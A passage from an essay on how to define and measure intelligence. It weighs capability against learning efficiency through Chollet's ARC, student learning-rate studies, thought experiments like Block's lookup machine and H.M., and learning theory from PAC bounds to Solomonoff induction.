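The ranking also depends on which tasks are included. Suppose a specialist scores 0.9 on one task but cannot learn any of 99 others, while a generalist scores 0.5 on all 100. The specialist ranks higher on the one task both can learn, but if failures count as zero, the generalist averages 0.5 over all 100 tasks and the specialist 0.009. Chollet advises comparing systems only on tasks that all of them can learn. That would leave out the generalist's main advantage here, so anyone following his advice would have to report each system's breadth separately.

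The weights ω raise the same problem within a scope, and Chollet doesn't claim to solve it. He says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place every kind of intelligence on a single scale. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route around a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. People could look unintelligent if the scope were made up of tasks like finding the longest route.

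His solution is to judge AI on tasks that matter to humans. This is reasonable if we want to know how close AI has come to human intelligence, but it makes the result relative to human interests. Measures of capability involve the same kind of choice, so this isn't a reason to prefer them.

### Where priors end and learning begins

Chollet admits that fully measuring a system's priors would be impractical, so he wants every intelligence test to list the priors it assumes. For comparisons with humans, he takes the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that people start life with basic notions of objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and the geometry of space. He acknowledges that psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate.

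It is also unclear which inherited traits should count as priors. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world from inherited ways of learning, such as assumptions about cause and effect. He says a fair test should control for the knowledge but not for the ways of learning, which are part of the intelligence being measured. He concedes that the boundary is partly subjective. The brain's navigation machinery could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised way of learning. If it counts as knowledge, people are credited with more prior knowledge on a navigation task, and their learning looks less efficient.

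A machine's score depends heavily on when researchers start counting its experience. Suppose learner A goes through 900 of its 1,000 examples before they start. Its experience (E) falls from 80 to 8, and its priors (P) rise from 0.2 to perhaps 0.5. If GD stays at 0.5, A's score rises more than ninefold, although A is the same learner. The score rises because P can never exceed 1, whereas E has no upper limit. GD might fall, since A now starts closer to the solution, and this would cancel some of the gain.

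Language models raise the same problem. In Chollet's terms, pretraining counts as experience if we treat the training algorithm as the learner, and as priors if we treat the pretrained model as the learner. Chollet's advice to compare only systems with similar priors avoids the calculation, but it rules out many comparisons people want to make, including most between a pretrained model and a child.

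### Does it fit the ordinary meaning?

Learning efficiency is one of six definitions of intelligence that Chen evaluates using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Under these criteria, a good scientific definition should be close to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Chen says the learning-efficiency definition is testable and encourages researchers to design better learners, but finds it unsatisfactory on the other criteria.

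One of Chen's objections is that many studies show children learning better than adults, so Chollet's definition implies that human intelligence declines with age. Few people use the word that way. A defender could reply that adults know more, and that the everyday word covers both knowledge and the ability to learn. The definition is meant to separate the two, and Chollet says he isn't offering the "one true" meaning of intelligence.

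Chen also argues that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people. This objection is weaker, because if the test only asks for the memorised items, the generalisation difficulty (GD) is zero and so is the score. Chollet's formula also ignores how much clock time the learning takes.

A third objection is that two systems' learning curves can cross, and Chen asks which system is then more intelligent. Chollet's method can rank them only for a chosen target level of skill.

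Chen says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, and counts this against its simplicity. Chollet's paper makes no such assumption. It rates a system lower the more data the system needs, and its main criticism of other measures is that they let developers use as much data as they like.

In a reply that Gurevich quotes, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked more broadly what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet hoped his test would help answer this by predicting how well systems handle new problems outside it, but in 2019 he acknowledged that nobody had yet established how well it predicted this.

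That test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to Aguilera Briones, the sharpest criticism is that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something important. Aguilera Briones finds this reasonable, but adds that setting such a strict standard is still a choice.

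The defenders' reply also applies only to systems that fail. A system that passes may have generalised well or may have practised on enough similar puzzles, and we can't tell which from its score alone. Chollet warned of this danger when he introduced ARC, saying that the tasks might overlap and that developers might find shortcuts he had not foreseen. He compared his own hopes with those of Allen Newell, an AI pioneer who in 1973 expected work on chess to help explain human thought as a whole. In Chollet's view, researchers learned very little about how people think from Deep Blue's victory 24 years later.

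## Cases in which ability and learning come apart

Measuring most people's intelligence by what they can do gives much the same result as measuring it by how well they learn. To choose between the two definitions, we need cases where someone or something does well by one and badly by the other. Psychologists have looked for such cases among people for almost a century, and philosophers and AI researchers have invented more extreme ones.

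### Intelligence tests and gains from practice

In *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, Guilford (1967) described the ability to learn as the leading historical conception of intelligence. If that conception is right, people with high scores on intelligence tests should gain more from practice than people with low scores. Herbert Woodrow, who in 1921 had called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", later tested this prediction. In his experiment, 56 people practised seven tests for 39 days and also took other tests, including intelligence tests (Woodrow, 1938).

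In the 1946 review *The Ability to Learn*, Woodrow concluded that intelligence scores had little to do with how much people improved. People who improved a lot at one task did not reliably improve a lot at another, so there seemed to be no single ability to learn that an intelligence test could measure.

Gains are hard to measure, however. Woodrow warned in 1938 that equal increases in raw score may not be equal increases in ability, and that a different scale would considerably change his conclusions about gains. If one person goes from 50% to 60% correct and another from 85% to 95%, both gain ten percentage points. But many researchers measure performance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale the first person gains 0.41 and the second 1.21, about three times as much. People who start near the maximum score also have little room to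 improve, which can hide a link between intelligence and learning.

Later experiments found stronger links when the learning was more complex. Ben Williams and Sonia Pearlberg reported a study in 2006 in which people learned which word each of three keys produced after a given prompt. How well they learned was related to their scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Simpler memory tasks, such as learning pairs of words, showed no such relation. In 2009 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues found, in 169 adolescents, that this kind of learning predicted general intelligence even after they allowed for working memory and mental speed. Because the pairings are arbitrary, nobody knows them beforehand, so these tasks avoid the unequal starting points that complicate studies of gains.

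Such findings suggest that some kinds of learning correlate with test intelligence and others don't. They don't justify treating learning and intelligence as the same thing. Gagne (1967), in *Learning and Individual Differences*, remarked that measured intelligence can be called "learning ability" only by arbitrary definition, and complained that the intelligence-testing tradition had overshadowed research on how people differ in learning.

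### Do students learn at the same rate?

In 2023 the psychologist Kenneth Koedinger and three colleagues published *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They analysed 1.3 million practice attempts in mathematics, science, language and computing by nearly 7,000 learners, from elementary school to college. The records came from 27 datasets collected by tutoring programs, online courses and educational games.

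*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) explains how the statistical model fits a straight line to each student's performance on each skill, measured in log-odds. The line's height at the first attempt represents what the student knew at the start, and its slope represents the gain per attempt. A typical student started at about 65% correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. The table gives the number of attempts needed when students differ only in what they knew at the start or only in their gain per attempt.

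| | Student at the 25th percentile | Student at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Differing in starting level | 13 | 4 |
| Differing in gain per attempt | 8 | 7 |

Starting levels therefore mattered far more than rates of gain. The typical gain was 0.09 log-odds per attempt, and rates for the middle half of students differed by no more than 0.018. At constant rates, a student who starts at 55% and gains 0.099 per attempt would need 50 attempts to catch up with one who starts at 75% and gains 0.081, and by then both would be above 99%.

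Koedinger says in The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* that students were "making progress at the same rates". In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, he says that people who have had fewer opportunities may find a subject harder at first but will progress as much as anyone if they keep going. The claim applies to favourable conditions, in which students get enough well-designed practice.

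These results complicate the view that intelligence is learning efficiency. If we compare slopes, the students are nearly equal in intelligence, although their marks differ widely. If we count attempts to reach 80%, the student who needs four looks more than three times as efficient as the one who needs 13, but only because of a head start. Chollet's formula counts such a head start as a prior, so it would also rate the students as nearly equal.

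Two follow-up studies found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the model to over 15,000 students working on six mathematics topics in MATHia, a tutoring program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. The average gain per attempt ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 log-odds across the topics, while the gap between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles ranged from 0.006 to 0.118. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examines more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with weaker mathematics started lower on mathematical topics but improved at nearly the same rate as the others.

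The mathematics teacher Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the model starts measuring learning too late, because students usually read or hear an explanation before their first practice question. A student who understands the explanation at once begins practice at 75%, and one who half understands it begins at 55%. The model treats this difference as prior knowledge, although some of it may come from faster learning a few minutes earlier.

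Skycak supports this with the example of a seventh-grader whom he taught calculus using about 400 problems. The boy got a 5, the top mark, on an exam on which Skycak's class averaged 3.6 after about 4,000 problems each. Skycak and the boy had already talked about mathematics every weekend for three years, so we can't tell from this example whether he learned quickly or had a head start. But the general objection holds. A study would have to test students before and after the explanation to distinguish quick learning from a head start.

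Lee and colleagues raise the separate problem that the students practised different amounts. Many tutoring programs stop setting questions on a skill once a student has mastered it, so quick learners leave shorter records than slow learners. Learning curves also flatten with practice, so a straight line through the first ten attempts is steeper than one through a hundred. The model therefore compares slopes from different parts of the curve.

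They refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where they could do this, the estimated spread in starting level hardly changed, but the spread in gain per attempt rose by a median of 118%. They also analysed short and long records separately. Their results for one high-school geometry course imply that, in records of up to ten attempts, a student at the 75th percentile gained twice as much per attempt as one at the 25th, compared with less than 1.3 times as much in longer records.

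Neither ratio is simply correct, because short records mix students who mastered a skill with students who stopped working on it for other reasons. Skycak claims that the gap in the original study was already twofold, but Lee and colleagues' reported medians imply a ratio of about 1.2. The replication with MATHia can't resolve this, because it uses the same model on records of unequal length.

Laboratory studies can give everyone the same practice, as in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, where 22 people all completed the same 64 learning tasks and some consistently did better than others. Students seem to differ a great deal in what they know when they begin to practise, but how much they differ in learning rate is still uncertain. Even a twofold difference in learning rate would be small compared with the gap between people and many machines.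 According to Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues, in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, students typically master a skill in about a dozen attempts, whereas reinforcement learning often needs tens of thousands to millions of examples.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Cattell proposed that people build up crystallised intelligence by investing their fluid intelligence in learning. Tests of fluid intelligence use material that should be equally unfamiliar to everyone, such as a grid of abstract shapes with one missing. Tests of crystallised intelligence measure vocabulary or general knowledge. Scores on the two kinds of test usually go together, but they change differently with age. Fluid scores tend to peak in early adulthood and then fall, while vocabulary often holds up into people's sixties. A retired lawyer may know far more than she did at 25 but find new puzzles harder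 than she did then.

*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* applies the distinction to AI, comparing fluid intelligence to the process that trains a network and crystallised intelligence to the trained network. The comparison is only partly right, because tests of fluid intelligence measure a capability, reasoning about new problems, that probably helps people learn. They measure how many unfamiliar puzzles a person solves in one sitting, not how many examples the person would need to master a subject or what they remember the next day.

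A person can still reason well after losing almost all ability to form lasting memories of facts and events, as the patient known as H.M. did after brain surgery. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that H.M.'s IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. The rise may reflect fewer seizures or ordinary variation between tests. His memory quotient, on a scale where 100 is also average, was 67. He scored zero on the memory test's harder word pairs, even after repetition.

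Measured by IQ, H.M. was as intelligent after his surgery as before. A broader measure of capability would rate him lower, because he could no longer do anything that depended on remembering the previous week. If intelligence is how efficiently someone acquires lasting knowledge, he had lost nearly all of it. That is hard to accept, because he could still follow an argument and solve puzzles of above-average difficulty.

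A defender of the learning view has two replies. The first is that H.M. could still acquire some skills. Milner found that over three days he got steadily better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having done it before. The second is that he had to work out each new puzzle in the IQ test from information he had just received, which is a short-lived kind of learning. This second reply saves the definition but changes it, because defenders must now specify how long learning has to last. H.M. was intelligent if a minute of adaptation counts, but mostly wasn't if learning has to last until the next day.

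### Machines that look up the answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with the opposite profile. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. Block argued that the machine would pass for a person but have no intelligence, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

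Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be too long. If the judge chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 50 turns, the list would have to cover 10^150 sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. But Block argued that a definition of intelligence should also give the right answer about machines that are possible only in principle.

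Block's machine is as intelligent as a person if intelligence is judged by what it can do in an hour of typing. It is not intelligent under the learning definition, because all its ability was built in and it never learns anything. But a judge could not discover this through conversation. If the judge explained the rules of an invented card game, the machine would play it properly, because its list already contains sensible replies to that explanation. A supporter of the learning definition would therefore need to know how the machine was made before denying that it is intelligent.

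Defenders of the capability view can answer that any table small enough to exist would lack entries for some situations, and that wider testing would reveal this. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives a small example. A hidden yes-or-no fact determines the right action, and an irrelevant fact is visible alongside it. One program learns the rule, another memorises all four combinations in a table, and both are always right in training. In 1,000 simulated variations with one to four irrelevant facts, the program with the rule succeeded every time and the table about 54% of the time.

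*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* describes a similar case with data instead of programmers. An N-gram model is a simple language model that counts which word most often followed each short sequence of words in its training text. The internet holds roughly 10^13 tokens. If it held 10^(10^10), a number with ten billion zeros, an N-gram model trained on all of it might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earn a trillion dollars a year. The essay still calls this model "obviously less intelligent than GPT-4" because it could not generalise beyond its data.

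Under the capability definition, the model would be among the most intelligent systems ever made. That ranking is acceptable for a buyer or a regulator, because the model's products and dangers would be real, but it is misleading for someone who hopes that AI will make discoveries. Like Chollet's lookup table, the model needs a close match in its data, which can't include the results of experiments that nobody has done.

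This argument relies largely on the word "obviously", and the essay itself calls the question "really definitional". Its other example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, which it describes as more capable but less intelligent than the early language model GPT-2. This example doesn't distinguish between the two views, because Legg and Hutter's formula would also rate AlphaGo low, as it does Deep Blue.

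### A model that has stopped learning

A language model with frozen parameters is a more practical case, since most deployed models work this way. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, imagines a model that reliably answers some class of problems correctly. Its developers then freeze its parameters and remove all randomness from its calculations. Ng still counts the model as intelligent in that field, although it can no longer learn.

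Ng's example doesn't fully separate ability from learning, because neither step prevents in-context learning. The developers would also have to keep examples out of the input. Otherwise, the model resembles H.M. in that it can use the information it is given but keeps none of it afterwards.

Under the capability definition, freezing a model doesn't change how intelligent it is at that moment. If intelligence is lasting learning, the model's intelligence drops to zero when its developers freeze it, even though all its answers stay the same. That is a strange result for anyone choosing a product. Chollet would avoid it by calling the training process intelligent and the frozen model a product of intelligence. This is consistent, but it means that most of what people call artificial intelligence would not be intelligent.

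Freezing a model affects how well it performs later. If a company changes its accounting rules every month, a frozen model may do as well in January as a model that can still learn, but fall behind by June unless someone keeps adding the changes to its input.

### A newborn

A newborn can do almost nothing, but will learn to walk, talk and read. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* contrasts babies, which take about a year to walk, with foals, which usually walk within an hour. It suggests that a long childhood is the downside of people's flexibility.

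A newborn foal ranks above a newborn baby on present capability, and a pocket calculator is better than both at arithmetic. The baby ranks first under the learning definition if it needs less experience than the foal across a wide range of tasks. Many people would reject both rankings and say that the baby isn't intelligent yet but will be. Legg and Hutter's formula can express this view because it counts what the baby will learn if the horizon is long enough.

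Early intelligence tests scored children's ability relative to their age. Psychologists estimated a child's mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. Modern tests instead compare people with others of the same age. Under both methods, a child scores well by having learned more than others in the same number of years, so the score partly reflects how fast the child has learned.

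Jensen (1977) traced the everyday concept of intelligence to similar comparisons. He imagined a genius living alone on an island who has no concept of intelligence until a companion arrives. The genius notices that the two gather different amounts of information about the island in the same time and develop skills at different ages. Like an IQ tester, the genius compares learning by time, without counting examples.

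### Keeping both quantities

One response to these cases is to measure ability and learning separately. Ng distinguishes synchronic capability, the range and quality of what a system can do at a given time, from diachronic capability, its ability to become competent at a new set of tasks when the old set changes. (The terms come from linguistics, where they distinguish studying a language at one moment from studying its history.) Ng places Chollet's measure on the diachronic side. A system can therefore be highly intelligent in Ng's sense and a poor learner, or the reverse.

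Djordjevic draws a similar line between a stock and a flow, like the water in a bath and the water coming from the tap. The stock is useful internal structure, which means information inside the system that helps it predict or control things relevant to its goals. The flow is acquisition efficiency:

acquisition efficiency = increase in useful structure / energy dissipated while learning

A deployed model that no longer learns has zero acquisition efficiency, but Djordjevic stresses that it doesn't have zero intelligence, because its stock remains. The stock isn't enough either. In the miniature example, the table and the program with the rule each held one bit of useful information, yet they coped very differently with new situations. Djordjevic therefore adds a separate measure, adaptive reach, the average success rate across a range of environments.

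Both proposals leave open how to compare learners. Ng's definition of diachronic capability sets no limit on examples or time, so a system that adapts after a million examples and one that adapts after five both have it. Djordjevic divides by energy, a third resource besides examples and hours. In the miniature example the rule learner is 50% more efficient than the table, but this figure is calculated from an assumed number of memory operations and the theoretical minimum energy for each, not measured on a real machine. Either learner A or learner B from the first section could rank higher by energy.

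Separate scores for ability and learning describe the difficult cases better than a single score. After his operation, H.M. had about the same IQ as before but was far worse at retaining new facts, and his doctors needed to know both. A company can also use the two scores to determine whether a weak system needs more training or a better way of learning, which it can't determine from a low capability score alone.

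Two separate scores for ability and learning give only a partial ordering, like the one Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for. A healthy adult with an IQ of 112 ranks above H.M., but neither a newborn nor a frozen language model ranks above the other, because each is far ahead on one score. To rank them, we would have to decide how much weight to give present ability relative to future learning. An employer hiring for a week and one hiring for ten years could reasonably give opposite answers.

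## Sample efficiency and what counts as a sample

To score learning separately from ability, we have to count the examples a learner uses. In learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data, the sample complexity of a problem is the smallest number of examples that guarantees a good result. Calculating it requires first stating which rules the learner considers possible.

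### A bound for a finite set of rules

Suppose a program has to learn which emails a company blocks. An email can have any of 20 features, such as an attachment or an unknown sender, and the company blocks every email that has all the features on a secret list. Each feature may or may not be on the list, so there are 2^20 possible lists, or about a million. In learning theory, each possible list is a hypothesis.

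The program sees emails drawn at random, each marked "block" or "allow", and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. An unlucky draw could mislead it, so the theory asks only for a result that is probably approximately correct, a standard that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately" means that the chosen hypothesis is wrong about at most a fraction ε of new emails from the same source. "Probably" means that the chance of missing this target is at most δ. If one of the hypotheses is exactly right, the number of examples needed is at most

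(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof takes four steps:

1. A bad hypothesis, with an error rate above ε, gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. Its chance of fitting all of m examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits every example is less than |H| × e^(−εm).
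4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

If the company accepts 5% errors (ε = 0.05) and wants 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the sum for 2^20 hypotheses is (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05, so 370 examples are enough. If the program is given the information from the start that 15 of the features never matter, only 2^5 lists remain, and 162 examples are enough. This prior reduces the number of examples needed by 208, or about 14 for each feature it rules out.

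The guarantee holds only if the prior is correct. If the company's list includes a feature that the program ignores, none of the program's 32 hypotheses is exactly right, and more emails won't restore the guarantee.

Both versions of the program learn in the same way, but someone who saw only the numbers 370 and 162 might think the second learned better. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, calls sample efficiency "poorly defined without a specification of priors". He cites a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game to hide what people normally recognise, such as ladders and monsters. When the researchers hid the main visual cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. An AI program playing a smaller version was largely unaffected when they hid what objects were and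 what they were for, because it had never used that knowledge.

### No free lunch

A learner can't avoid the problem by starting with no assumptions. The 20 features allow 2^20 different emails. If the company might block any set of these emails, rather than following a list, there are 2^(2^20) hypotheses. The formula then gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly 14 times the number of different emails.

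The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that if every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen. For example, three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of email. If a program has seen five of them, those examples give it no information about the other three. All eight ways of labelling those three are still equally likely, so any method will be right about half the time.

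No learner, therefore, is sample-efficient on every conceivable problem. One learner can still beat another on all the problems people care about, because real-world labels are not random and its assumptions fit their patterns better.

### Frames, facts and bits

The sample count also depends on the unit. Atari 100k, a test in which AI programs learn old video games, allows 100,000 actions per game. The program repeats each action for four frames, so according to Knoche that is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. A person who played for two hours might count the same amount of play as 30 games.

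The usual unit for language models is the token, but a model can read billions of tokens and see a particular fact only twice. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital. They trained eight small models on the same amount of Wikipedia text, about five billion tokens. The models answered 79% to 89% of questions correctly when the fact appeared at least 1,024 times, but only 26% to 33% when it was rarer. Within each design, the larger model did better on the rarer facts.

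This count is rough, since a sentence can mention Germany and Berlin without calling Berlin the capital. A model can also work out a fact from related ones. The curve fitted by Christoph and colleagues gives a 12% chance of a correct answer about a fact with no counted appearances, although part of that may be lucky guessing among the listed options.

Counting raw bits can distort comparisons between people and machines, because most of the bits that reach a learner are redundant or irrelevant to the task. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates in a comment on Knoche's post that more than 99% of the data reaching a person's brain is visual, though he notes the calculation is controversial. Yet people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't need sight. By his estimate, counting raw bits would make them look at least 100 times as sample-efficient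 as sighted people, which is absurd.

### Bits learned per trial

The neuroscientist Markus Meister (2022) avoids this problem in *Learning, fast and slow* by counting only the bits an animal learns about its task. He subtracts the uncertainty about the right actions after training from the uncertainty before it. If an animal must match each of m situations with one of n possible actions, there are n^m ways to do it, and learning the right one takes m × log2(n) bits. A child who learns to match 26 animal names with 26 pictures gains 4.7 bits per name.

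This lets him compare very different tasks. The table uses his figures, with the last column calculated from them.

| Learner and task | Bits learned | Trials | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse or rat learns to fear a sound paired with a shock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse learns the route to a reward in a maze | 9 | about 10 | 0.9 |
| Cat learns to open a puzzle box | about 8 | 5–20 | 0.4–1.6 |
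| Monkey learns to reach in eight directions on cue | 14 | 8,500 | 0.002 |
| Mouse learns to turn a wheel towards an image | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |
| Rat learns to tap twice, 0.7 seconds apart | 0.55 | 14,000 | 0.00004 |

Meister treats these as rough estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two, which hardly matters when the rates differ by a factor of 10,000. The same species can be at both ends of this range. Mice learn a route with many turns from about ten rewards, but need thousands of trials to learn which of two ways to turn a wheel. Complexity can't explain the difference, because the wheel task is simpler.

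One possible explanation he suggests for the thousands of trials is the mouse's prior. Nothing in a mouse's natural life would lead it to expect water from turning a wheel towards a picture. If the mouse finds that link 1,000 times less plausible than one between a smell and food, it should require evidence 1,000 times as strong.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because evidence from separate trials multiplies. Suppose the true rule predicts the reward every time, while the rival idea is that rewards come at random half the time. Each trial doubles the odds in favour of the true rule, and ten trials multiply them by 1,024, so a perfect reasoner would need about ten extra trials to overcome the low prior. Meister has two other explanations that fit the numbers better. A mouse may chase coincidences, such as an itch on the rewarded side three times in a row. Before it can connect the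 unfamiliar images with actions, its brain may also have to develop cells that respond to them, which would be slow.

The unit still matters in Meister's comparison. He counts a cat's successful escapes, but a cat may try several hundred actions in five minutes in the box, and counting every action would make its learning look much slower. Counting trials also leaves out what a learner is told. People can play a new card game decently within minutes of hearing the rules, because the explanation supplies most of the information, whereas he expects monkeys to need months.

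### Repeats and imagined practice

If a program goes over the same 1,000 examples four times, it has seen either 1,000 or 4,000 samples, depending on whether repeats count. Some programs also practise inside their own model of a game, as a person might play chess in their head. Byrnes discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Suppose 100 games against a real simulator were enough to learn the rules, and AlphaZero could have played the rest inside its own model. Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding how such a system learns.

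He accepts the lower count for a practical purpose. A company whose robot breaks every few hundred attempts wants to know how many real attempts it needs, and imagined ones use only compute. For comparing machines with people, he argues that the extra practice should count, because a person replaying a memory isn't paying much attention to anything new, so mental practice takes the place of fresh experience. Another commenter on Knoche's post suggested that people may run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, in which case we undercount human practice too. Byrnes finds this implausible, and nobody has a way to count unconscious practice.

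### When the count begins

A teenager might learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche objects that this figure leaves out nearly two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with other people, which he compares to pretraining. A 17-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 100,000 hours of experience since birth. The count could also include evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one trial.

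Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with everything a self-driving car has recorded, but he says humans still have the advantage when counting from birth. He argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did. Knoche replies that such a system might be too large for a car's computer. Counting from birth and counting from the first lesson can both be useful, as long as the same starting point applies to both learners.

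The starting point also matters when a language model learns in context. According to Knoche, a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, making it as efficient as any person if we start counting samples at the beginning of the conversation. But in-context learning is inefficient for repeated use, because the model's parameters stay fixed and it needs the example again in every conversation, or 1,000 times for 1,000 users.

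### The area under the data curve

We still need to turn the whole learning curve into a single number. Counting the examples needed to reach one target ignores the rest of the curve. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) uses the area under the curve instead. The paper rescales accuracy so that 0 is the accuracy before fine-tuning and 1 is the best attainable accuracy, usually human level. The score is the average rescaled accuracy across all amounts of data up to 5,000 examples, so it is near 1 if a few examples are enough to reach the best attainable accuracy.

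They used the measure to compare 30 tasks by fine-tuning one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on seven amounts of data from 50 to 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks, while on others it barely moved until some threshold and then rose sharply. Accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how much data a task would need.

The score depends on whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. Je and Raffel use a logarithmic axis, which gives each doubling of the data the same width, because accuracy changes most when data is scarce. Suppose a model gains nothing until it has 500 examples, then immediately reaches maximum accuracy. On a linear axis up to 5,000 examples, it scores 0.90 because it is at the maximum for nine-tenths of the range. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 5,000, it scores about 0.27. A buyer who can easily collect 5,000 examples would prefer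 the linear score, while one who struggles to find 50 would prefer the logarithmic score.

Setting the starting accuracy to 0 removes a model's head start from pretraining, but not the effect of pretraining on how fast it improves. The measure therefore shows how well a model with a given prior uses new data on a given task. It can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the learning method.

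### How much a perfect reasoner could learn

Learners differ in how well they use data, so we might ask how little a perfect learner would need. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and weights each by 2^(−program length), the weighting that Legg and Hutter later used for environments. It discards a program when an observation contradicts it, and predicts the outcome with the most total weight among the remaining programs.

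This method makes at most K mistakes in predicting a series of ones and zeros, however long, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the series. All the programs together start with a total weight of at most 1, and the shortest correct program has a weight of 2^(−K). Each time the method predicts wrongly, programs with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong bit, and the method discards them. It never discards the correct program, so the remaining weight can't fall below 2^(−K), which allows at most K halvings. If the series is partly random, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit have an expected total of at most K × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 K.

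Knoche wrote that a learner with a flat prior, one that treats a vast number of hypotheses as equally likely, needs enormous amounts of data even for simple tasks. One reader of his post objected that Solomonoff induction needs a lot of data only if the thing it is learning is very complex. Another pointed out that its prior is far from flat. No prior over infinitely many hypotheses can be flat, because equal weights above zero would add up to infinity. So even this ideal reasoner depends on its prior to learn efficiently, and it would learn slowly in a world where complicated rules were common.

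No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it requires infinite computation. The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, not their timing. Two theories can agree on the first million observations and differ on the next one. Until then, the method can predict perfectly without identifying which theory is true.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people underestimate how much a superhuman reasoner could learn from little data. He claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a serious hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory of gravity.

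Yudkowsky starts from the theoretical limit on learning from data, which is that each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore at best pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses, and an uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits. Yudkowsky accepts that repetition adds nothing and that a bit unrelated to a question can't help answer it, but he thinks even Einstein fell far short of the limit. He also points out that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of general relativity before physicists had a use for it, so the theory's mathematics doesn't have to come from the images.

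In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), the physicist who writes as titotal replied that the images contain the wrong kind of information. The first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot, perhaps including that objects exist in three dimensions, but after 20 frames of steady acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than a low-resolution one.

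Falling apples may even count against Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, because two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. The attraction between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. The observer could explain the fall by gravity only by imagining an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took astronomical measurements, such as that of a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. titotal then revealed that the apple and the grass in the post's illustrations were generated by software that contained neither theory.

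Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One suggested in the comments on titotal's post that general relativity follows almost automatically from quantum theory, which would make it a simpler hypothesis than it looks. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute.

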